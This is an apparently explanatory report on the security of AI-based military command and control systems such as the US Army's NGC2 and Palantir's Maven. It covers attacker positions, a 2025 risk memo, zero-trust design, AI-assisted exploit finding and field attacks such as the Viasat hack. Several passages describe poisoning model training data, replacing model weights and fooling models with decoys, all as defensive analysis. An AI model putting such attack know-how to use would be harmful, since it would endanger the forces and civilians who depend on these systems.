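# Securing AI-Based Military Command and Control Systems Against Hacking

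## What an AI command and control system is and what attackers want from it

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a commander understands a situation, makes decisions and directs forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) uses NATO's definition, which stresses commanders' authority and responsibilities, to study the Danish armed forces. In practice, C2 means planning, issuing orders and monitoring the results. For most of the last century, it relied on radios, paper maps and large staffs. Armed forces are now adding AI to merge sensor data, predict what an enemy will do and recommend actions.

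Militaries adopt these systems mainly for speed. Officers often describe a commander's work as a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American officer John Boyd developed to explain air combat in Korea. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) traces Boyd's influence through several generations of US doctrine, which holds that success often goes to the side that completes the loop faster and more accurately.

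Most AI in military command and control is decision support software, which informs or recommends a decision that a person is meant to make. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of such software. The software takes in data of every kind, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its store of knowledge with other authorised users, and connects directly to older military systems. Because the software can pass on an order once a person approves it, an attacker who controls the software is only a step or two from the weapons.

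Ukraine, Israel and China all use or are trying out systems of this kind, but the American ones are the best documented.

### The four layers of NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's programme for a new command system built from shared data and many commercial applications. It replaces a collection of older systems that each served one function, such as artillery or logistics. Smith (2026), in *NGC2*, an article by an Army colonel, describes four layers, which run from the bottom up roughly as follows:

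- The transport layer is the networks that move data: radios, satellite links, private 5G.
- The infrastructure layer is the hardware that hosts the software, including servers that travel with units in the field.
- The data layer cleans, tags and synchronises information from different sources so that any application can use it.
- The application layer is the programs that soldiers actually open. Smith expects 90% of the Army to operate in this layer.

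The data layer matters most for security because everything above it reads from it. Before NGC2, a false report in the artillery system might have stayed there, but now the logistics planner and the airspace manager may be working from it too. Anduril, a defence technology company, leads the work on a common data layer with Palantir and a smaller firm, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

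The Army has fielded only part of this. Two divisions spent about a year experimenting with prototypes, and in July 2026 one of them, the 4th Infantry Division, took its version to the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, called the result "ready, but not done" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *‘Ready, but not done’*). III Armored Corps has since begun to receive only the transport and infrastructure layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is to get all four layers, with software deliveries planned from October 2026. The corps would like to finish by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander said the pace depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

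### From a sensor report to an order

Suppose a satellite photographs a tank. A computer-vision model, which is software trained on labelled images, marks the object and classifies it. XVIII Airborne Corps already handles satellite images this way and puts the detections on a live map layer that the whole staff can see at once, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. In NGC2, the transport layer carries the report to a server, and the data layer tags it and groups it with the Army's other data about that location. The tank then appears on the common operating picture, a merged map of friendly and enemy forces.

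Prediction and recommendation come next. Software might estimate where the tank's unit is heading, or which friendly batteries will run short of shells if they fire on it. It might then propose a course of action, which is a candidate plan for reaching the objective that specifies the battery, the ammunition and the road for the resupply trucks. These steps are the least settled in the chain, and Smith presents resupply forecasts and AI help with courses of action mostly as things NGC2 will make possible.

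In the 4th Infantry Division's exercises, models review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander chooses whether to order a fire mission, according to *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). Ellis told Breaking Defense (2025) more bluntly that the AI identifies a tank, "which generates the fire mission." The two accounts are consistent if the software generates a draft that awaits approval, which seems the most likely reading.

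After approval, the order goes down through the transport layer to the guns. According to Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney in AFCEA's *Army Officials Propelling NGC2 Development Forward*, sensors then scan the target again to assess the damage, and that assessment restarts the loop. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*, Ellis later put the division's processing time at under four minutes per target.

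Part of the gain in speed comes from no longer having people retype data. An artillery sergeant major explains in the U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* that data now goes "machine to machine", which removes typing errors. But a soldier retyping a grid reference might have noticed that it lay in the wrong valley, and the new process gives people fewer chances to catch such mistakes.

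### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, does similar work across all the US services and at higher headquarters. It merges drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, and logistics and supply data. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official description of the system as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to the Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The Army's version connects to AFATDS, the older system that directs artillery. After a human approves, it automatically sends the target information and firing orders to AFATDS, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

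XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, a team of 20 was using it for targeting work that had occupied 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. The comparison deserves some caution because the two settings were very different, but it has done a lot to sell the system. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September, after a surge that began with the war in Iran, it had over 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Since October, the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers, and the Coast Guard is also pursuing the system, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

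The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Defenders therefore have fewer systems to guard, but one successful break-in could expose information that an attacker once had to collect from several places.

### Which models are in use

The computer-vision models that recognise objects in images are in daily use, chiefly through Maven. Other kinds of model are at very different stages.

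Predictive models estimate something that nobody has yet observed. CSET's 2025 brief *AI for Military Decision Making* distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as the path of a missile, from predictions about people, for which there are neither accurate models nor directly observable data. Data on war is also scarce, and enemies try to deceive. A forecast of an enemy general's next move may look as confident on a screen as a forecast of fuel consumption, but it deserves far less trust. It is also harder to check, so a corrupted version might be mistaken for an ordinary bad guess.

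Planning models search possible actions for those that score best on a measure such as time or risk. They match weapons to targets, schedule aircraft and choose routes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, report that some systems already in operation present commanders with ranked courses of action. But coverage is patchy, and the planning tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose for ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes do not yet exist. The main obstacle they found was that data sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

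Language models read and write text, so they can summarise intelligence reports or draft orders. The department has fielded them widely for general work, and its GenAI.mil service has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols's *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). Drinkall's survey of US programmes also includes models cleared for classified networks from late 2024. Drinkall could only infer from the Maven contract that Maven involved language models.

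An agent is an AI system that can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. The Pentagon's best-known agent project is Thunderforge, a prototype awarded to Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril in March 2025. Its agents are meant to run wargames and draft operations plans under human supervision. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, April 2026) described military agents as the next step, with adoption to come over the following few years. Drinkall distinguishes between chatbots that advise, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act. An attacker who takes over an adviser still has to persuade a person to accept bad advice, but one who takes over an agent with authority to act may not have to.

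### What needs protecting

Security specialists speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means keeping the system's information from the enemy. An enemy who can read the list of nominated targets can move the listed units before the shells arrive. The enemy also learns which of its units are not on the list, and therefore which hiding places work.

Integrity means that data and software stay unaltered. An attacker who changes a vehicle's label in the system from friendly to hostile, or shifts its coordinates by a kilometre, makes the system mislead the forces that rely on it.

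Availability means that the system stays usable. During the July exercise, it suffered without any hacking. DefenseScoop's reporter found equipment overheating and connections dropping fairly often, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. An enemy who jams the links or wipes a server would cause the same loss of service and could choose when it happens.

A system is compromised if an attacker can read, alter or disable any part of it. Alteration, or loss of integrity, is probably the hardest to notice, because operators will see that a screen has gone blank but may not see that a map is slightly wrong.

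### Where an attacker may stand

What an attacker can do depends on where the attacker starts.

- Someone with no access at all can still alter the outside world that the sensors observe, with decoys, camouflage or staged movements. This needs no password, and no administrator can revoke it.
- Someone who can alter data can add, change or delete reports on their way to the data layer or inside it. The same position may allow tampering with the examples from which a model learns.
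- Someone who holds a user's account, whether a thief or a disloyal soldier, can read what that user may read and do what that user may do. With more than 100,000 people on Maven, a defender has to assume that somebody will lose a password.
- Someone who supplies software, or who breaks into a supplier, can put hostile code inside the system before anyone switches it on. More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), and in October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications for it, as Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reports. The 4th Infantry Division went from eight applications at one large exercise to somewhere in the thirties or forties at the next.
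- Someone who holds the model itself has its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how it behaves. A stolen copy gives white-box access, full knowledge of the model, and lets the attacker rehearse in private until a trick works. An attacker who can replace the weights in service can change what the model does. The Army wants soldiers and developers to be able to adjust models near the front, Heininger reports, which would put copies in places that are harder to guard than a data centre.

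These positions differ greatly in how hard they are to reach. Any army can put out decoys, but stealing a model from a classified network would take a serious intelligence operation or a careless supplier. One position can also give an attacker another. A stolen account may allow its user to enter reports, and a supplier's engineer may have access to the weights.

### Why a state would bother

The advantages these systems offer also make them attractive targets. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, argued in July 2026 that whichever side senses, processes and strikes fastest wins, and called this "the decisive advantage" that NGC2 provides. An opponent who agrees has good reason to slow the system down, and even more reason to make it produce wrong results at full speed. Dependence on the system makes it a more attractive target, because a headquarters that has learned to do its targeting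 with 20 people instead of 2,000 no longer has the extra staff to fall back on.

This inference rests on American statements about American strengths and does not establish what planners in Beijing or Moscow intend. Evidence of Chinese interest in the technology loosely supports it. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* recounts a Reuters report that researchers from three Chinese institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. People who build such a tool are well placed to work out how to mislead someone else's, but building one does not show that they plan to attack one.

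An attacker's aims also differ between peacetime and war. In peacetime, a spy inside the system would want to keep reading plans undetected. In war, a state could use the same access to corrupt or disable the system, but doing so risks exposing the access, so the state might save it for a critical moment.

### What AI adds to ordinary hacking

People write the rules in a conventional program, so when a flaw turns up, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and send out a patch. A trained model has no line of code that defines a tank. Its behaviour comes from data and is spread across a very large number of weights, and reading those weights does not reveal how the model will treat a new image. If the model is a company's proprietary product, the armed forces may not even have the weights to examine. Trabucco and Larsen describe dependence on such "black box" models as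 a serious concern, made worse by the threat of hostile data corruption.

Repair is harder too. Engineers can retrain a model on corrected examples, but that takes data, computing power and a new round of testing, and it may disturb behaviour that was fine before. Some weaknesses survive retraining in another form. Secure computing is a further difficulty for the military. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper in September that it is one of the department's biggest challenges and that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Until a flawed model is repaired, a unit may have to filter what goes into it or stop using it.

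An attack can therefore succeed without a break-in. Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* makes the general point that adversarial data can distort an AI system's decisions in unpredictable ways. A well-made decoy can produce a wrong recommendation even when every server is running as designed and every login is genuine. CSET warns that models also fail without an attack when conditions differ from their training data. War reliably creates such conditions. A staff officer looking at a strange recommendation may have no quick way to tell sabotage from ordinary error.

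AI command systems are still vulnerable to ordinary hacking because they consist mostly of conventional software, accounts, servers and radios. The Army's 2025 security memo on an NGC2 prototype dealt with weaknesses of this kind.

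## Access control, activity logs and application software

In an internal memo on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the Army's information office, rated the NGC2 prototype "very high risk". As the prototype's authorising official, Chiulli decides whether the Army can accept its security risk. Stone (2025) describes the memo for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Chiulli worried most that an enemy could get into the platform and stay there unnoticed.

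Anduril had won the $100 million prototype contract only months earlier, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. It had a version running in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. Chiulli seems to have thought this pace was part of the problem. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes the memo's reference to "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

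None of the reported findings concerned AI, so an attacker could have exploited the weaknesses without knowing anything about machine learning.

### Any user could open everything

Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." Anyone with a valid login could reach every application and all the data on the platform, regardless of clearance or job.

The prototype had no internal limits on access, so an intruder who stole a supply clerk's password could open classified material that the clerk had no reason to see, not just supply records. An attacker could therefore target the most careless user in the division instead of the well-guarded accounts of senior officers. A disloyal soldier could have opened the same material with their own password. Chiulli also warned of data spillage, in which secret information ends up where it does not belong, even without an attacker.

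It is unclear from the published accounts whether users could change data as freely as they could read it. If they could, an intruder with the clerk's password could also have changed a target's coordinates.

The safeguard is least privilege, the rule that each user, program or AI agent gets only the access its task needs. It limits what a thief can do with a stolen password, though it does not prevent the theft. Somebody has to decide what access every post in a division needs, and keep the list current as units swap people and tasks. If the limits are too tight, an officer may be locked out of a critical feed during combat. The work and the risk probably explain why a team in a hurry would put this off.

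### Nobody could see what users did

The prototype kept no log of users' actions. A log is a running record of who opened or changed what, and when.

If a system kept no activity log, an intruder could copy its target list every night without leaving a trace. Even after discovering the theft, commanders could not tell which plans the enemy had read, so they would have to assume it had read all of them and change them all. Investigators who found a wrong coordinate also could not check whether a person had altered it or a sensor had misreported it.

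The system should record every access and store the records where an intruder cannot edit them. Logs help stop intruders only if someone reviews them, but a division produces far more entries than people can read. In practice, software therefore models each account's usual activity and raises an alarm when it changes. A spy who opens only what the account's real owner would open may never set off that alarm. Logging works best combined with least privilege, because an account with narrow access gives such a spy less to read.

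### Applications that nobody had assessed

The platform also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

These figures are not comparable, because someone had already judged the 25 flaws to be serious, while the 600 or more in the other three applications were raw findings. Automated scanners often flag code that is harmless or that an attacker cannot reach. The Army therefore did not know whether those three applications were safer than the one with 25 flaws or much worse.

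A serious flaw can let an intruder run hostile code inside an application and use whatever access that application has. On a platform where anyone could reach everything, one badly written mapping tool might have exposed the rest of the system. A supplier's employee could get the same result by planting the flaw on purpose.

Engineers can scan an application's code before admitting it to the platform. They can also require a software bill of materials, which lists all the application's components, so that they can quickly tell whether a flaw reported in a widely used component affects them. Finally, they can isolate each application so that it can reach only its own data. Isolation deserves the most weight because it still helps when the scan misses something.

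### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Both statements could be true without contradicting Chiulli. Software can change a good deal in four weeks. Palantir's answer covered only part of the complaint, because the memo was about the assembled prototype and the outside applications on it.

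Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, gave the most specific reply, telling Reuters in early October that teams had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks and that "only one application" still had flaws under repair. Garciga also expected Palantir's cloud service, which NGC2 relies on, to receive a standing authorisation the following week that would let it deliver updates faster.

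The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, is stronger than the statement the article quotes from Garciga, who spoke of triaging vulnerabilities and putting "mitigations in place". A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit, for instance by switching off the feature that contains it, but may not remove the flaw.

Garciga's most concrete remarks were about flaws in applications. Access control and logging are matters of design and usually take longer to fix than a faulty line of code. Later in October, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described proper access control as a goal. "We really want to achieve that," he told reporters, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The Army may have had simpler limits in place by then, but it did not yet have the version it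 wanted.

There is little public evidence from the months after that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed NGC2's costs and schedule in *Army Modernization* (2026) but did not examine its security. GAO also summarised an Army test report on an exercise held in January and February 2026. The testers praised progress in all four layers and listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the tasks for future events.

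The memo does not seem to have hurt the programme. In October 2026 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

### Security at the July 2026 exercise

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* is the best account of how the 4th Infantry Division protected NGC2's applications in the Mojave Desert, though it relies on what officers and officials told a small group of invited reporters.

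Joe Welch, who runs the Army's command and control modernisation, said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational system. Rey said that security teams keep scanning as they integrate new software and while soldiers use it. Army leaders said that they had kept out vendors who could not meet the security requirements, but did not say how many. If all this happens as described, it directly answers the complaint about unassessed applications. Ellis, the division's commander, argued that the alternative of building everything first and then taking it apart for inspection "would take forever".

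Scanners check mostly for patterns that have caused trouble before, so they may miss a function that a hostile insider has carefully written to look like any other. Monitoring software while it runs can catch some of what scanners miss. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators looked into whether someone had compromised it. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the division described the episode to Axios, which does not report what the investigators found.

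Whatever they found, the incident suggests progress since Chiulli's memo, because the division could see what its software was doing and act on it within the system. It is weaker evidence that the division can monitor its users, since a misbehaving application and a person who reads more than they should leave different traces.

Automatic quarantine may also give attackers a way to disable an application they cannot break into. They might make the artillery application look suspicious, for example, so that the defenders' own tools switch it off. A unit would benefit from deciding in advance which applications the software may isolate on its own and which need a person's agreement first.

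The division also changed how soldiers log in. An earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly type long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to redesign it so that a soldier logs in once and further checks run in the background. This improved security as well as convenience, because people who find a login unbearable tend to share passwords or never log out. But sessions also stay open longer, so the background checks have to detect if the tablet changes hands.

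Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, also assessed NGC2's defences alongside the tests over the preceding year. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, told Axios that the findings went directly to the developers, but did not say what they were. The GAO's summary may therefore reflect only a division of labour between two Army organisations.

### How zero trust handles one request

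Older networks mostly check people at the edge and trust them once they are inside, so one stolen password can give an attacker wide access. Zero trust checks every request for access, including requests from inside the network. The three main requirements Rey lists for NGC2 are identity management, data labelling and attribute-based access control, which decides each request using facts about the person, the device and the data.

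Suppose that a battalion operations officer is planning a river crossing, and the officer's planning tool asks for a classified feed from a sensor that overlooks the far bank. In simplified form, the request would go like this:

1. The officer logs in on a tablet. An identity service confirms who the officer is. It also confirms that the tablet belongs to the Army and has its latest security updates.
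2. The planning tool sends the request. The tool has an identity of its own, so the request carries both the officer's name and the tool's.
3. A policy service, which is a program that answers such requests with yes or no, looks up the relevant facts. They might include the officer's clearance, unit and current post, and the level of secrecy that the tool may handle.
4. The policy service reads the label on the feed. Somebody attached this label when the data entered the system, and it gives the classification, the origin and the area that the sensor covers.
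5. The service compares the two sets of facts. This officer has the right clearance, and the battalion is operating on that stretch of river, so the answer is yes. An officer with the same clearance in a battalion 200 kilometres away would get a no.
6. The permission is narrow, as least privilege requires. The tool may read the feed but not alter it, and only for the next few hours.
7. The system logs the request, the answer and the reason for it.
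8. When the tool asks again, the checks run again. If the officer has reported the tablet lost in the meantime, the answer changes to no.

An intruder who steals this officer's password can now use it only from an approved tablet and see only the information available to one battalion, and the system records the activity. The 2025 prototype would have given the intruder access to everything and kept no record.

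The scheme depends heavily on the labels. If someone marks a secret feed as unclassified, every later check will pass it. Merged data is harder to label, and merging data is the purpose of NGC2. When software combines a secret image with an unclassified road report, or a language model summarises both, the result needs its own label. The cautious rule is to give it the highest classification among its sources, but on a map that draws on hundreds of sources, this would soon hide most of the picture from most of the people who need it. A looser rule lets secrets leak through summaries. It is unclear whether any armed force has a good answer to this yet.

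Poor connections cause another problem, because a tablet that has lost its link cannot reach the policy service. Designers have to choose between refusing access, which may leave the battalion without information it needs, and relying on the service's last decision, which may be out of date. Zero trust also does little to stop people from misusing access that their jobs require. An AI agent needs tighter limits than the person it works for, because it may make hundreds of requests in the time an officer makes one.

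It is hard to judge from outside how far the Department of Defense has got with zero trust. In a Senate hearing record from the U.S. Congress, the chair's side expected the department's zero trust programme, and a related one called Thunderdome, to be ready by 2027. But Harper (2026) reports in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that in November 2026 Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads the department's cyber defence command, was still pressing for common designs and more training to prepare for zero trust. Stanton warned that without a standard architecture the force could not move as fast as it needs to.

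### AI has made flaws easier to find and use

An application that passed its assessment in 2025 may not be safe in 2026, even if its code has not changed, because AI models have become much better at attacking software. An attacker must both find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide margin of error (3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two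 or three months ahead.

Epoch's verdict on finding flaws is more guarded. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. However, Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage behind the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Results from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, provide some support for this view. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

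Epoch concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. In 2025, the NGC2 team had three applications with over 200 findings each, and nobody had sorted them. Models of this kind could help a defender work through that backlog, but they could also help an attacker who had obtained the same code.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5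 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

### Where the "tenfold" figure comes from

In September 2026, Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), drawing on a Washington Post report, attributed a "tenfold" spike in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's ageing networks to AI.

Stanton made the remark in a speech on 10 September at a cybersecurity conference in Washington. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, published at the time, reports that Stanton said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix for it. In this account, Stanton was talking about zero-days in general and gave no figure for Pentagon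 networks. The account also doesn't say when the increase began or how the vulnerabilities were counted.

So the number is better read as a commander's impression of the scale of the problem than as a measurement of the Pentagon's own systems, though Stanton may have seen figures that are not public. Epoch's count for May also shows a rise, to about 3.6 times the 2025 level, but it covers recorded flaws at 21 organisations and is not a count of zero-days. Saying that AI "caused" the rise is a little misleading, because most of these flaws had probably been in the software for years and AI helped people find them.

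### Patching under pressure

Stanton's other points have firmer support and matter more for a system like NGC2. Security teams used to fix critical flaws first and leave the minor ones. Stanton said AI makes this riskier because an attacker can now chain together several flaws that look insignificant alone. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both tried Mythos Preview, reported that the model combined low-severity bugs into serious exploits. This helped them see which minor bugs to fix.

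The other difficulty is installing patches quickly enough. When a company publishes a patch, anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Attackers then try to write an exploit before users install the fix. A model that writes exploits well shortens the time defenders have, and Epoch expects that defenders will need to patch flaws much faster if such models become widely available.

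An army is badly placed to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Some of its computers ride in vehicles with poor links, and a unit in combat cannot stop to restart its map. The department also has a backlog, because by Stanton's account it has put off maintenance for three decades. Patches also sometimes break things. Discussing AI agents that reconfigure networks, Stanton refused to accept an automated change that might cut off an infantryman whose radio depends on the network in a firefight. A hasty patch could do the same harm.

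Delaying a patch leaves a known vulnerability open, while rushing it may take down the system it was meant to protect. Testing on a copy of the network, as Stanton suggested for agents, would reduce the risk of an outage but take time. Least privilege and isolation make delay less dangerous, because a flaw in an application that can reach very little is less urgent to fix.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software

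AI now writes code as well as searching it for flaws, and the Department of War has set rules for both old and new ways of working. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September, covers software from development to retirement.

Several of its requirements match the gaps Chiulli found a year earlier. Software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how it was built and how secure it is. Each system's bill of materials must list outside products. Developers must test against a common set of requirements that includes least privilege, and Cyber Command specifies which activity logs programmes must supply. Vendors must report critical flaws, and any flaws attackers are already using, within a period set by the department's chief information officer. In addition to automated checks, programmes must plan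 periodic tests by independent government teams.

Developers must treat code written by an AI model as "unverified input" and put it through much the same review and security testing as code written by a person. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Teams may not enter non-public code or documents into AI services that the department has not approved, and they must keep a record of the models and versions they used. Developers remain accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be in trouble if things go badly.

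How much protection the human approval gives will depend on what each programme counts as "critical". The login system clearly qualifies. An error in a routine that converts map coordinates from one format to another could send shells to the wrong hillside, even though the routine might seem minor. Reviewers may also struggle with volume, since AI can produce code faster than people can read it.

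The instruction also places strong emphasis on speed. It requires authorising officials to accept standard evidence from one another instead of repeating assessments. This saves months when the first assessment was good, but if it was careless, its mistakes affect every programme that relies on it.

The instruction also exempts software funded from the department's research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use, which matters for systems like NGC2. Some exemption makes sense, since full paperwork would stop experiments. But prototypes can get close to real operations quickly. By the end of September 2025, the month of Chiulli's memo, Anduril was advertising that soldiers at Fort Carson had fired 26 live howitzer missions with NGC2.

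## Field devices, communication links and encryption

Zero-trust checks run on servers that an army controls. The tablets, radios and antennas that connect to those servers are in trenches and moving vehicles, where the enemy can capture them, jam them or cut the satellite link they depend on. The soldiers who use them are often tired and in a hurry, which makes it easier to trick them into typing a password on a fake login page.

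A jammer can block a radio link without hacking it, by transmitting noise on the same frequency so that the receiver can't pick out the message. Encryption doesn't help, because noise drowns out an encrypted message as easily as a plain one. *A Review on C3I Systems' Security* (Ahmad, Dharmadasa et al., 2021) describes command networks that mix short-range radio, satellite links and mobile-phone technology. One jammer rarely cuts off every link in such a network, but each extra link adds equipment to protect and often another company to trust.

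### The attack on the Viasat satellite network

On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems there and across Europe. The modems used KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the attack to a network on the ground and finds no sign that the intruders touched the satellite. They entered through a misconfigured VPN, a gateway for remote staff access, and moved to the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent commands that overwrote key data in the modems' memory.

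CyberScoop later gave a slightly different account of how the attackers got in. It reported that they failed to log in to the VPN on the evening before the invasion, then found a working credential hours later. Both accounts could be true if the misconfiguration made one stolen credential enough to get in. CyberScoop estimates that the attack damaged 40,000 to 45,000 modems.

A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the attackers had used "the normal function of the management plane". The modems therefore received hostile commands in the same form as routine ones. Signing each command would have helped only if Viasat had kept the signing key out of the intruders' reach. Requiring a second person to approve any command sent to thousands of modems at once might have helped more.

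Viasat could restore some modems with over-the-air updates and shipped replacements for the rest, nearly 30,000 by the end of March. "They were down and down hard," the NSA's Rob Joyce said of the modems in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022), which draws on Reuters reporting. Mailing a new modem to a household is slow, and getting one to a unit under fire would be much harder.

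The effect on Ukraine's forces was smaller than early reports suggested. Many outlets quoted Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, describing a "huge loss in communications". Zhora explained in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the military had lost a backup service and that its main links kept working. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly, but Reuters found contracts showing that KA-SAT served Ukrainian military and police units. Those units may have bought the consumer service through a distributor, which is how Viasat sold most of it.

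### Phishing for soldiers' accounts

Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map, much like NGC2's common operating picture. In December 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned that attackers were phishing Delta's users. Some of the phishing messages came from a Defence Ministry employee's hijacked email account. The attackers told users to update their security certificates for Delta, but the download installed programs that stole documents and browser data, which can include saved passwords. It is not clear from the warning how many users were deceived or whether the attackers got into Delta.

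More recent attacks have targeted the messaging apps that soldiers use alongside official systems. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes web pages that imitated Kropyva, an app that Ukrainian troops use to direct artillery. A soldier who scanned the QR code on these pages linked their account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to the attackers' device, which then also received every new message. The attackers did not need to break Signal's encryption or install malware on the phone.

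Black reports that Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, helped front-line Russian troops link the Signal accounts on captured phones to its own servers. The phone owner's contacts might keep writing to the group chat for weeks without noticing the link.

In March 2026, the FBI and CISA warned that Russian-linked actors had compromised thousands of commercial messaging accounts, according to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report*, which does not say how many belonged to soldiers. *Russian Hackers Shift Tactics* (2025), by Ukraine's communications security agency, SSSCIP, found that Russian groups moved between 2022 and 2024 from destroying systems on a large scale towards collecting intelligence. A Signal account linked to an attacker's device can keep supplying information until someone checks the linked devices, whereas destroying a modem reveals the attack at once.

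### Infamous Chisel

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said in August 2023 that it had blocked an attempt by Sandworm to enter the armed forces' combat data exchange system. The SBU concluded that Russian forces had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and planned to use the tablets' existing access to enter the system and spread malware. It found nearly 10 malware samples. Romanenko (2023) reported the announcement on 8 August in *Russian secret services try to penetrate operation planning electronic system*.

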